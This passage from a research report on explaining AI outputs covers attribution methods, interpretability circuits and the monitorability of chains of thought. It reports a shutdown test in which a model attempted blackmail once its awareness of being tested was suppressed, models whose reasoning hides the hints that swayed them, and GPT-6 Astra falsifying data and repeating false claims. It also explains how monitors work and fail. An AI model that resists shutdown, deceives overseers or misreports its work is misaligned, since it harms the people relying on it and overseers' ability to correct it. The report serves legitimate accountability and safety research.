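The kind of link needed depends on the legal claim. The publishers' claim that OpenAI copied their articles for training requires showing only that the articles were in the data. A scheme that paid writers according to how much their work contributed to an answer would need to establish causation. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to unfair payments or blame. Given their results on facts, nobody should yet use the scores to divide money.

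### Proving that a text was in secret data

When the training data is secret, an outsider can try membership inference, which uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a text was in that data. Most such tests check whether the model's error on the text is unusually low. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object that nobody can calculate how often these tests wrongly indicate that a text was used, because that would require training the same model many times without the text. Testers often compare the text with articles published after the model was trained instead. But newer articles mention different dates and events, so the test may only be distinguishing old articles from new ones.

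Zhang and colleagues propose a sounder test, which publishers must prepare in advance. A newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article and later compares the model's error on that number with its error on every other possible nine-digit number. If the model never trained on the real number, the chance that it ranks among the k numbers with the lowest error is at most k in a billion, so it would rank in the top thousand at most one time in a million. The test can't help with articles that developers have already collected, and a developer could strip the numbers out.

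Extracting a long passage from a model is also sound evidence that the model was trained on it, as earlier extractions of Times articles illustrate, but extraction often fails. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

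A developer that wants to hide its sources could also paraphrase them before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, and the performance of nine membership tests dropped sharply, although the model kept the underlying knowledge. They also point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that membership tests on image generators are unreliable too, and noted that a yes-or-no result wouldn't show the similarity between images that copyright law requires.

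### What each method offers in a dispute

| Method | Access it needs | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Many queries, with a score for each answer | Hints about which parts of a prompt to test |
| Integrated Gradients | The weights | The same, with less computation |
| Changing the prompt and asking again | Ordinary access | Evidence that a name or other detail changes the answer |
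| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | Candidate documents to remove or investigate |
| OLMoTrace | The full training data, but not the weights | Proof that the data contains a passage |
| Random numbers in articles | The model's probabilities, and preparation before training | Strong evidence of training on a marked article |
| Extracting a long passage | Ordinary access, sometimes the weights | Strong evidence of training on the passage, and of copying in the output |

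In a privacy dispute, a person can search an open corpus for her address and ask the developer to delete it. She has to find every copy, including any that are worded differently. The search tool also makes such details easier for strangers to find.

Influence scores can suggest which training examples to remove to reduce bias and other harmful behaviour. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that one method rated most harmful and retrained the model, which became safer. But these methods confuse harmful conversations with polite refusals of harmful requests. When the researchers mixed such refusals into the data, the method's detection score on an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score of a classifier that uses only the text barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, so an auditor with access to the data would do better to start with a classifier.

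OLMoTrace and influence functions both need the training corpus, which OLMoTrace searches and influence functions score. A substitute corpus can mislead, because influence software ranks whatever documents it receives and puts one of them first even if the real source is missing. The summaries of data sources that some laws require don't contain the text these tools need. Outsiders then depend on the developer's own searches, and the parties may dispute whether those searches even exist. After the publishers accused OpenAI of concealing its search tools, the company denied misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, as Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

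## Tracing a model's computation through features and circuits

An attribution score links an input to an output but leaves out the computation in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe that computation by looking for features and circuits. Features are directions in a model's activations that appear to represent recognisable concepts, and circuits are connected parts of the model that together produce a behaviour. This work requires access to the model's weights.

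### Why single neurons are hard to read

The second half of each layer transforms each position's list of numbers using many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and, if the result is high enough, fires and adds something to the list. Many neurons fire on several unrelated subjects, so researchers can't interpret a model simply by finding the texts that make each neuron fire and naming the neuron after them.

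The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This works because only a few concepts come up at a time. A passage about Dallas is seldom also about frisbee, so the model can use some of the same neurons for both with little confusion. If this is right, researchers should look for a combination of neurons that recurs whenever a concept comes up.

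### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find such combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to apply the technique to language models. It approximates an activation as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and b is the bias, a fixed list from which the sum starts. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, a list of the same length as x that stays the same for every text. The strength fᵢ is how active that feature is in this particular text. It is never negative and is zero for most features. The number of features, n, is usually much larger than the length of x. The autoencoder computes each strength as

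fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a number that sets how easily the feature fires. In training, the software adjusts all these lists to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

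Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (2.3, 2.9), and b = (0.5, 0.5). The features must supply the difference, (1.8, 2.4). The three available directions, each of length 1, are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use f₁ = 1.8 and f₂ = 2.4, or f₃ = 3 alone. Both reconstruct x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.42 for the pair and 0.30 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. It also favours lowering f₃ slightly to 2.95, which adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. The penalty therefore makes the description simpler but somewhat less accurate.

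The loss does not reward features for meaning anything to people. Researchers find that many features do correspond to recognisable concepts, but the features they get depend on how they train the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across different starting values. The loss above gave more stable features than TopK, a popular variant that has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features should be treated as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. An analyst who finds no feature for deception might therefore have found one with an autoencoder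 trained from different starting values.

Some features also fire on more than half of all tokens, even though the method is designed to produce features that seldom fire. Researchers had wondered whether the method created these features by mistake. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they are real, since some of them track properties that are always relevant, such as a token's position in the text.

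### Labels, and what random networks show about them

A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Language models do this cheaply, which matters when there are millions of features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used labels written by language models as a starting point, but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

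People also mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two-digit numbers, they could check each label against all 10,000 possible problems. They had interpreted one feature as "the sum ends in 5", but it actually fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Few subjects allow such a complete check, and the researchers ask how much worse their labels must be for the dozens of features related to refusing a request.

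*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores for feature labels fail to separate a trained model from one whose weights are random. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input words, so a feature can fire reliably on the word "digital" and get an accurate label. A good score therefore shows that the label fits the texts on which the feature fires, but not that the model uses the concept.

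One remedy is to report every score beside a random baseline, the kind of comparison *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes. Another is to change a feature's strength and see whether the model's output changes as the feature's label implies. An outsider who wants to know what caused an output can learn much more from this second test.

### Building an attribution graph

Even a perfectly labelled feature describes an activation in isolation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, but most behaviour arises from features interacting across layers. Anthropic's researchers map these interactions in an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others in producing one output.

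They begin by training a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the list that enters a layer's neurons and predicts what the neurons will add to it, so it can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹→ˡ a¹ + D²→ˡ a² + … + Dˡ→ˡ aˡ

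Here xˡ is the list that enters layer l, and aˡ holds the strengths of that layer's features. The table of weights Eˡ computes the strengths, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The tables D turn the features of layer l and all earlier layers into ŷˡ, the prediction of what layer l's neurons add. As with the autoencoder, training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

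The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the original model's neurons and keeping its attention, which moves information between positions. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features. About 235 of these are active on a typical token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so roughly a fifth of the variation in the neurons' output is missing.

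**Error terms.** To study a particular prompt, the researchers hold attention fixed at the original model's pattern and add back the difference between the real neurons' output and the transcoder's prediction. The final output then matches the original model's exactly. This match isn't evidence for the graph, because the researchers put in whatever was missing. Adding the difference is useful because the missing part then appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves.

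**Nodes and edges.** The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of it adds directly to the input of t. With invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature with a strength of 6 and a weight of 0.5 adds 3 to the input of a "Texas" feature. If a "state" feature adds 1 and an error node 0.5, the total is 4.5, and the Texas feature fires if this exceeds its threshold. The contributions simply add up because attention stays fixed.

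A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it, keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They first take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to 1. In the example, the Dallas feature supplies 3/4.5, or 67%, of the input to the Texas feature. If Texas supplies 40% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the output node, then Dallas's influence on the output along this path is 0.67 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 13%. A node's total influence is the sum of its influence along all paths to the output.

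Researchers choose how much of a graph to prune, so its clarity depends partly on how much they leave out. In an acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, the default setting kept 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less kept 236 nodes, with a score of 0.87. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features explain. The researchers then grouped related features by hand into "supernodes" because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

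### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output would be the same in both cases, so no behavioural test on this prompt alone could distinguish them.

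In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote "say Austin". On a second path, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". Besides this two-step reasoning, the graph contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas.

These paths belong to the replacement model, so the researchers checked them by changing features inside the real one. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results fit the graph. However, a feature's strength is never negative in normal use, so the experiment puts the model in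 a state it wouldn't otherwise reach.

For the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been irrelevant, replacing them would probably not have produced California's capital. Swaps with places that aren't American states also worked, but some required a stronger intervention.

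The technique holds the model's earlier layers at fixed values, which guaranteed part of the agreement between the graph and the experiments. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the final answer. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the intervention more likely to succeed.

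Broader checks suggest that a link between neighbouring layers deserves more confidence than a long chain of links. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the real model still responded in fairly similar ways, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. When one feature was switched off, the size of the effect on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's prediction.

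According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found much the same circuit outside Anthropic's models, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights are public. *ADAG* then automated the analysis, using software to group the features and a language model to describe what activates each group and what the group promotes. Independent replication on another developer's model is better evidence than another experiment by the same team, though this example is among the simplest and most studied in the field.

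### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit the figure is hard to quantify, and it depends on what they found satisfying. The prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so the proportion could be quite different in ordinary use. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

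Attention causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature was active on the token after "(b)" in the prompt. It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened through attention, which the method holds fixed. The graph would be useless to an auditor, who only needs to know why the model chose that option over the others.

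Unusual prompts are also hard to trace. The researchers gave the model a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This limitation matters because people who attack a model's safeguards often write this kind of prompt.

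A graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity helps explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher would have to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the reason by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

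When researchers find no evidence of a mechanism, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks it or the method missed it. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model activated features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it began the line ending in that word. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

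Larger dictionaries would help with some of this but can make features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Someone who monitored only one "say during" feature would miss many cases, and the same could happen with a feature for a dangerous subject.

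### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

When a circuit passes its tests, other circuits may pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a definition that also applies to large models. Researchers switch off every connection outside a proposed circuit and measure the model's accuracy on a task. The circuit is ε-faithful if accuracy stays within a tolerance, ε, of the full model's. When two circuits both pass, their overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 20 of them shared, overlap by 20/180, or about 11%. An analyst who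 found only one would have no sign that the other existed.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. It argues that the circuits have different parts but do the same job, so it matters little which one is chosen. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. Both may be right about the circuits they examined, so an outsider can't assume that different circuits are interchangeable.

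*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The paper also compared two standard ways to remove a neuron: setting its output to zero and substituting a value from another text. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so anyone who reports that a neuron "matters" should also report how they removed it.

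According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it is still an open question whether circuits made of features have as many alternatives as circuits made of neurons or connections. A defender of attribution graphs can also reply that the most interesting claims are often coarse. Many circuits could lead from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and the claim that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step would be true of all of them. But that reply doesn't help if the dispute is about which components caused an output.

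### Reading unspoken words in newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a method that needs neither a dictionary of features nor written labels. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer l, they compute

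Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

score = softmax(W × norm(Jₗ hₗ))

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The table Jₗ records how much each number in h_final changes when a number in hₗ changes slightly. Jₗ is averaged over positions and a thousand prompts, so it reflects an activation's general effect and not just its effect in one sentence. Norm rescales the result, W is the model's own final step, which turns an activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

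When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step questions, and the answer matched the new intermediate word in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A success rate over a set of prompts is much better evidence than a few chosen examples. The failures are harder to interpret, since the model may have taken a shortcut or the lens may have missed the intermediate step.

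This work also addresses an objection to the Dallas experiment, which is that the California features might contain a little of "Sacramento", so that activating them would supply the answer directly and skip the second step. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this with their own directions. If the direction for "ant" worked by containing some "6", swapping it should take effect at the same depth in the model as swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which is good evidence that the model computes the intermediate step before the answer.

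The lens has two limits. First, a word can appear in it without influencing the output. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French", the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Second, information can influence the output without appearing in the lens. The model could continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, which depends on the length of the lines, but no number appeared in the lens.

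The words the lens can show account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, although extensions can handle some longer phrases, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers treat the lens's selectivity as part of their argument, comparing the small set of concepts it reveals to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously available in the brain. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

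The most important experiment for accountability uses a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as it read the prompt. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). It still declined in the great majority of runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

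An outside tester who saw only the outputs would have recorded a perfect result. Removing the directions may have affected the model in other ways, so 7% isn't an estimate of how it would behave in a real office. But the experiment shows that the perfect result depended partly on the model recognising the test, which someone relying on that result would want to know. Finding out how well such methods detect flaws in general, and whether simpler ones do better, requires tests on models whose flaws are already known.

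### Which models outsiders can study

Outsiders can't repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. They can use the same methods on open models, and several groups have built tools that make this easier. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people explore the graphs and also hosts Jacobian-lens results for open models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

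Most outsiders also need someone else to train a dictionary of features for the model, since training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive. Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope for its open model Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features to trace the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B through Neuronpedia. A language model then wrote four or five variations on a prompt, keeping its structure but changing the names and places, to check what each feature responds to. Testing a feature this way gives a better basis for labeling it than reading a list of examples.

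| Model | Public weights | What researchers have examined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | The Dallas prompt, with public features and Neuronpedia |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes | The Dallas prompt, with a circuit much like Claude's |
| Pythia, up to 1.4B | Yes | Whether several circuits explain one behaviour |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | Attribution graphs, by Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | No | The Jacobian lens, by Anthropic |

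The open models in the table are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The Jacobian lens should be easier to apply to larger open models because it requires no dictionary, but running those models takes a lot of hardware. For closed models, outsiders can study the interactive graphs that Anthropic published with its papers. They can check whether a graph supports Anthropic's description of it, but Anthropic chose the prompts, trained the transcoder and ran the interventions.

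### What an outsider can assert from a graph

If the interventions succeed, an outsider can claim, for example, "On this prompt, this version of the model used features associated with Texas to produce 'Austin', and when we replaced them with California features, it answered 'Sacramento'." If the weights are public, an opponent can run the same experiment. Without the interventions, the outsider can say only that the graph suggests the model used those features, because the graph describes the replacement model. To claim that the model usually works this way, the outsider would need a success rate over many prompts, like the one Gurnee and colleagues reported.

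An outside auditor can't use a graph to show that a model lacks some harmful computation. Lindsey and colleagues think their methods could eventually be used in safety audits, but warn of "a very significant likelihood" that the current ones would miss what matters.

A newspaper would also struggle to use an attribution graph to show that a chatbot copied stored wording. The Dallas graph contained both a two-step path and a shortcut, so even a short factual answer couldn't be classified as purely reasoning or purely memory. A long passage would need a separate graph for every token.

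*Explanation Multiplicity* examines circuits filed as evidence rather than published as research, and concludes that such evidence doesn't survive reasonable changes in the analysis. It also cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct. A regulator who receives a graph as evidence could therefore ask for the transcoder, pruning threshold and intervention method used to make it, and have someone else repeat the analysis with different choices. If "Texas" still appears as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin", the claim that the model used that step is much safer.

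## Explanations that a model writes about itself

Attribution graphs take a specialist to read, and for closed models only the developer can make them. Explanations in ordinary words are much easier to use. They can come from the reasoning many models write before answering, from a model's reply when someone asks why it acted as it did, or from separate models researchers train to describe activations. Training may have rewarded something other than accuracy in these explanations, even though they can sound like a witness's account.

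### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, token by token like any other text. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This rewards reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, whether or not it lists everything that influenced the answer.

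An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually caused the output. Researchers can't easily observe the cause, so they usually look for behaviour that contradicts the explanation. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions on standard questions, without planting misleading clues. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

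### The hint experiment

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of faithfulness, which adds hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

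Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models:

1. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint.
2. For each question, he picked a wrong answer at random and asked again six times, each time with a different hint towards that answer.
3. He counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the hinted one.
4. For those cases, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

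He also used a second method, which accepted any chain containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The results for the five hints that added text to the prompt were:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
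| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude counted an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

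These higher rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed.

For the professor hint, the second method accepted a chain that mentioned the professor even if its argument didn't depend on him. That might be enough to detect that a hint was present, but not to establish why the model changed its answer. Rates from studies that use different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

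The experiment may also make models look slightly less faithful than they are. Young ran each version of a question once, and adding almost any text to a prompt can change an uncertain model's answer. Some of the new answers will match the hint by chance, and in those cases a chain that doesn't mention the hint has left nothing out.

Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect how often a model mentions it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average over all hints would obscure this difference.

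### Asking a model why it acted

When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model writes new text that continues the conversation. Ordinary training doesn't compare this text with the computation behind the earlier answer. Models learn largely from human writing, so their explanations tend to resemble human ones. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Their attribution graph instead showed one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

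A model may also misreport what it did, which is worse than misdescribing how it did it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model occasionally falsified data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when a human asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections.

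*Position* (2026) describes testing an explanation by changing the factors presented as decisive, which is a better test than asking the model again. The paper applies this test to chains of thought, but it works for any explanation. Suppose a model says it rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low. A tester could raise only the income. If the model still rejects the application but approves it when only the name changes, its explanation was wrong. Like changing the name on a CV, this test requires only ordinary access to the model.

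A model could pass this test and still leave out other factors. *Position* also proposes training models to match their explanations. That should make the explanations more useful for predicting behaviour, though the training could achieve this by changing the behaviour instead of correcting the explanations.

### Monitorability

Someone overseeing a model may not need a complete account of its reasoning. Monitorability is how easily a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour. A chain of thought that leaves out most of the computation can still be monitorable for cheating if any cheating reliably appears in it.

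OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first model did. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applies OpenAI's tests to 12 models, describes three types:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests check whether the monitor can identify the steps that led to a solution, such as the theorems used in a proof.
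- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something about the final response, such as whether the code in it cheats.

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

The score multiplies sensitivity, the share of real cases that the monitor catches, by specificity, the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, so a score near 0.25 shows little or no skill.

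Other researchers use "monitorability" for a different score. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of successful runs that the monitor attributes to a hint by the share that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time without a hint and 80% with one. The hint must then have caused at least three quarters of the successes in runs that included it. If the monitor attributes 60% of the successes in those runs to the hint, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect 1. Two developers' monitorability scores are comparable only if they used the same formula and equally capable monitors.

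### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier model. The system card compares the two models according to what the monitor could read:

| What the monitor could read | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
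| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row exists because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap mostly closes when OpenAI compares long chains of similar length.

It doesn't on two tests, one of which consists of health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. This is the same failure as in the hint experiment. However, Astra's final answers on this test cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone who read only the answers would have learned more from Astra's.

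Some individual results rest on few cases. OpenAI leaves out any outcome-property result with fewer than three positive cases, but with exactly three, the monitor's sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. OpenAI also says that some of Astra's higher scores in the second row reflect the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall decline is more credible than any single comparison because it appears across most of the tests and OpenAI had little to gain from announcing it.

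OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that the model respects security and safety restrictions better than its predecessor. The company says it won't accept further declines "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model is safe. It doesn't state the limit there, so outsiders can't tell when a later model reaches it.

### When a task requires written reasoning

A language model can do only so much computation before it produces its next token. If a problem requires more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. The text is then part of the computation, so a model that needed many steps to plan something harmful would probably reveal some of the plan. OpenAI's results partly support this, since longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also hasn't seen evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside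 unrelated text.

A model may be unable to reach its answer without a chain of thought, yet that chain of thought can still leave out the factor that a monitor is looking for. For example, a model might need a long calculation to value a house and write out every step without mentioning that the seller's asking price influenced its first estimate. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even when the model needed the chain of thought to reach its answer.

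The number of tasks that require written reasoning may also be shrinking. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, Astra could still do far more than earlier models. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that models can now do tasks about ten times as long without written reasoning. OpenAI has no current plans to let users turn Astra's reasoning off.

New designs could speed up this trend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed safety experts. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard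 for monitorability. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

### How training can separate the text from the cause

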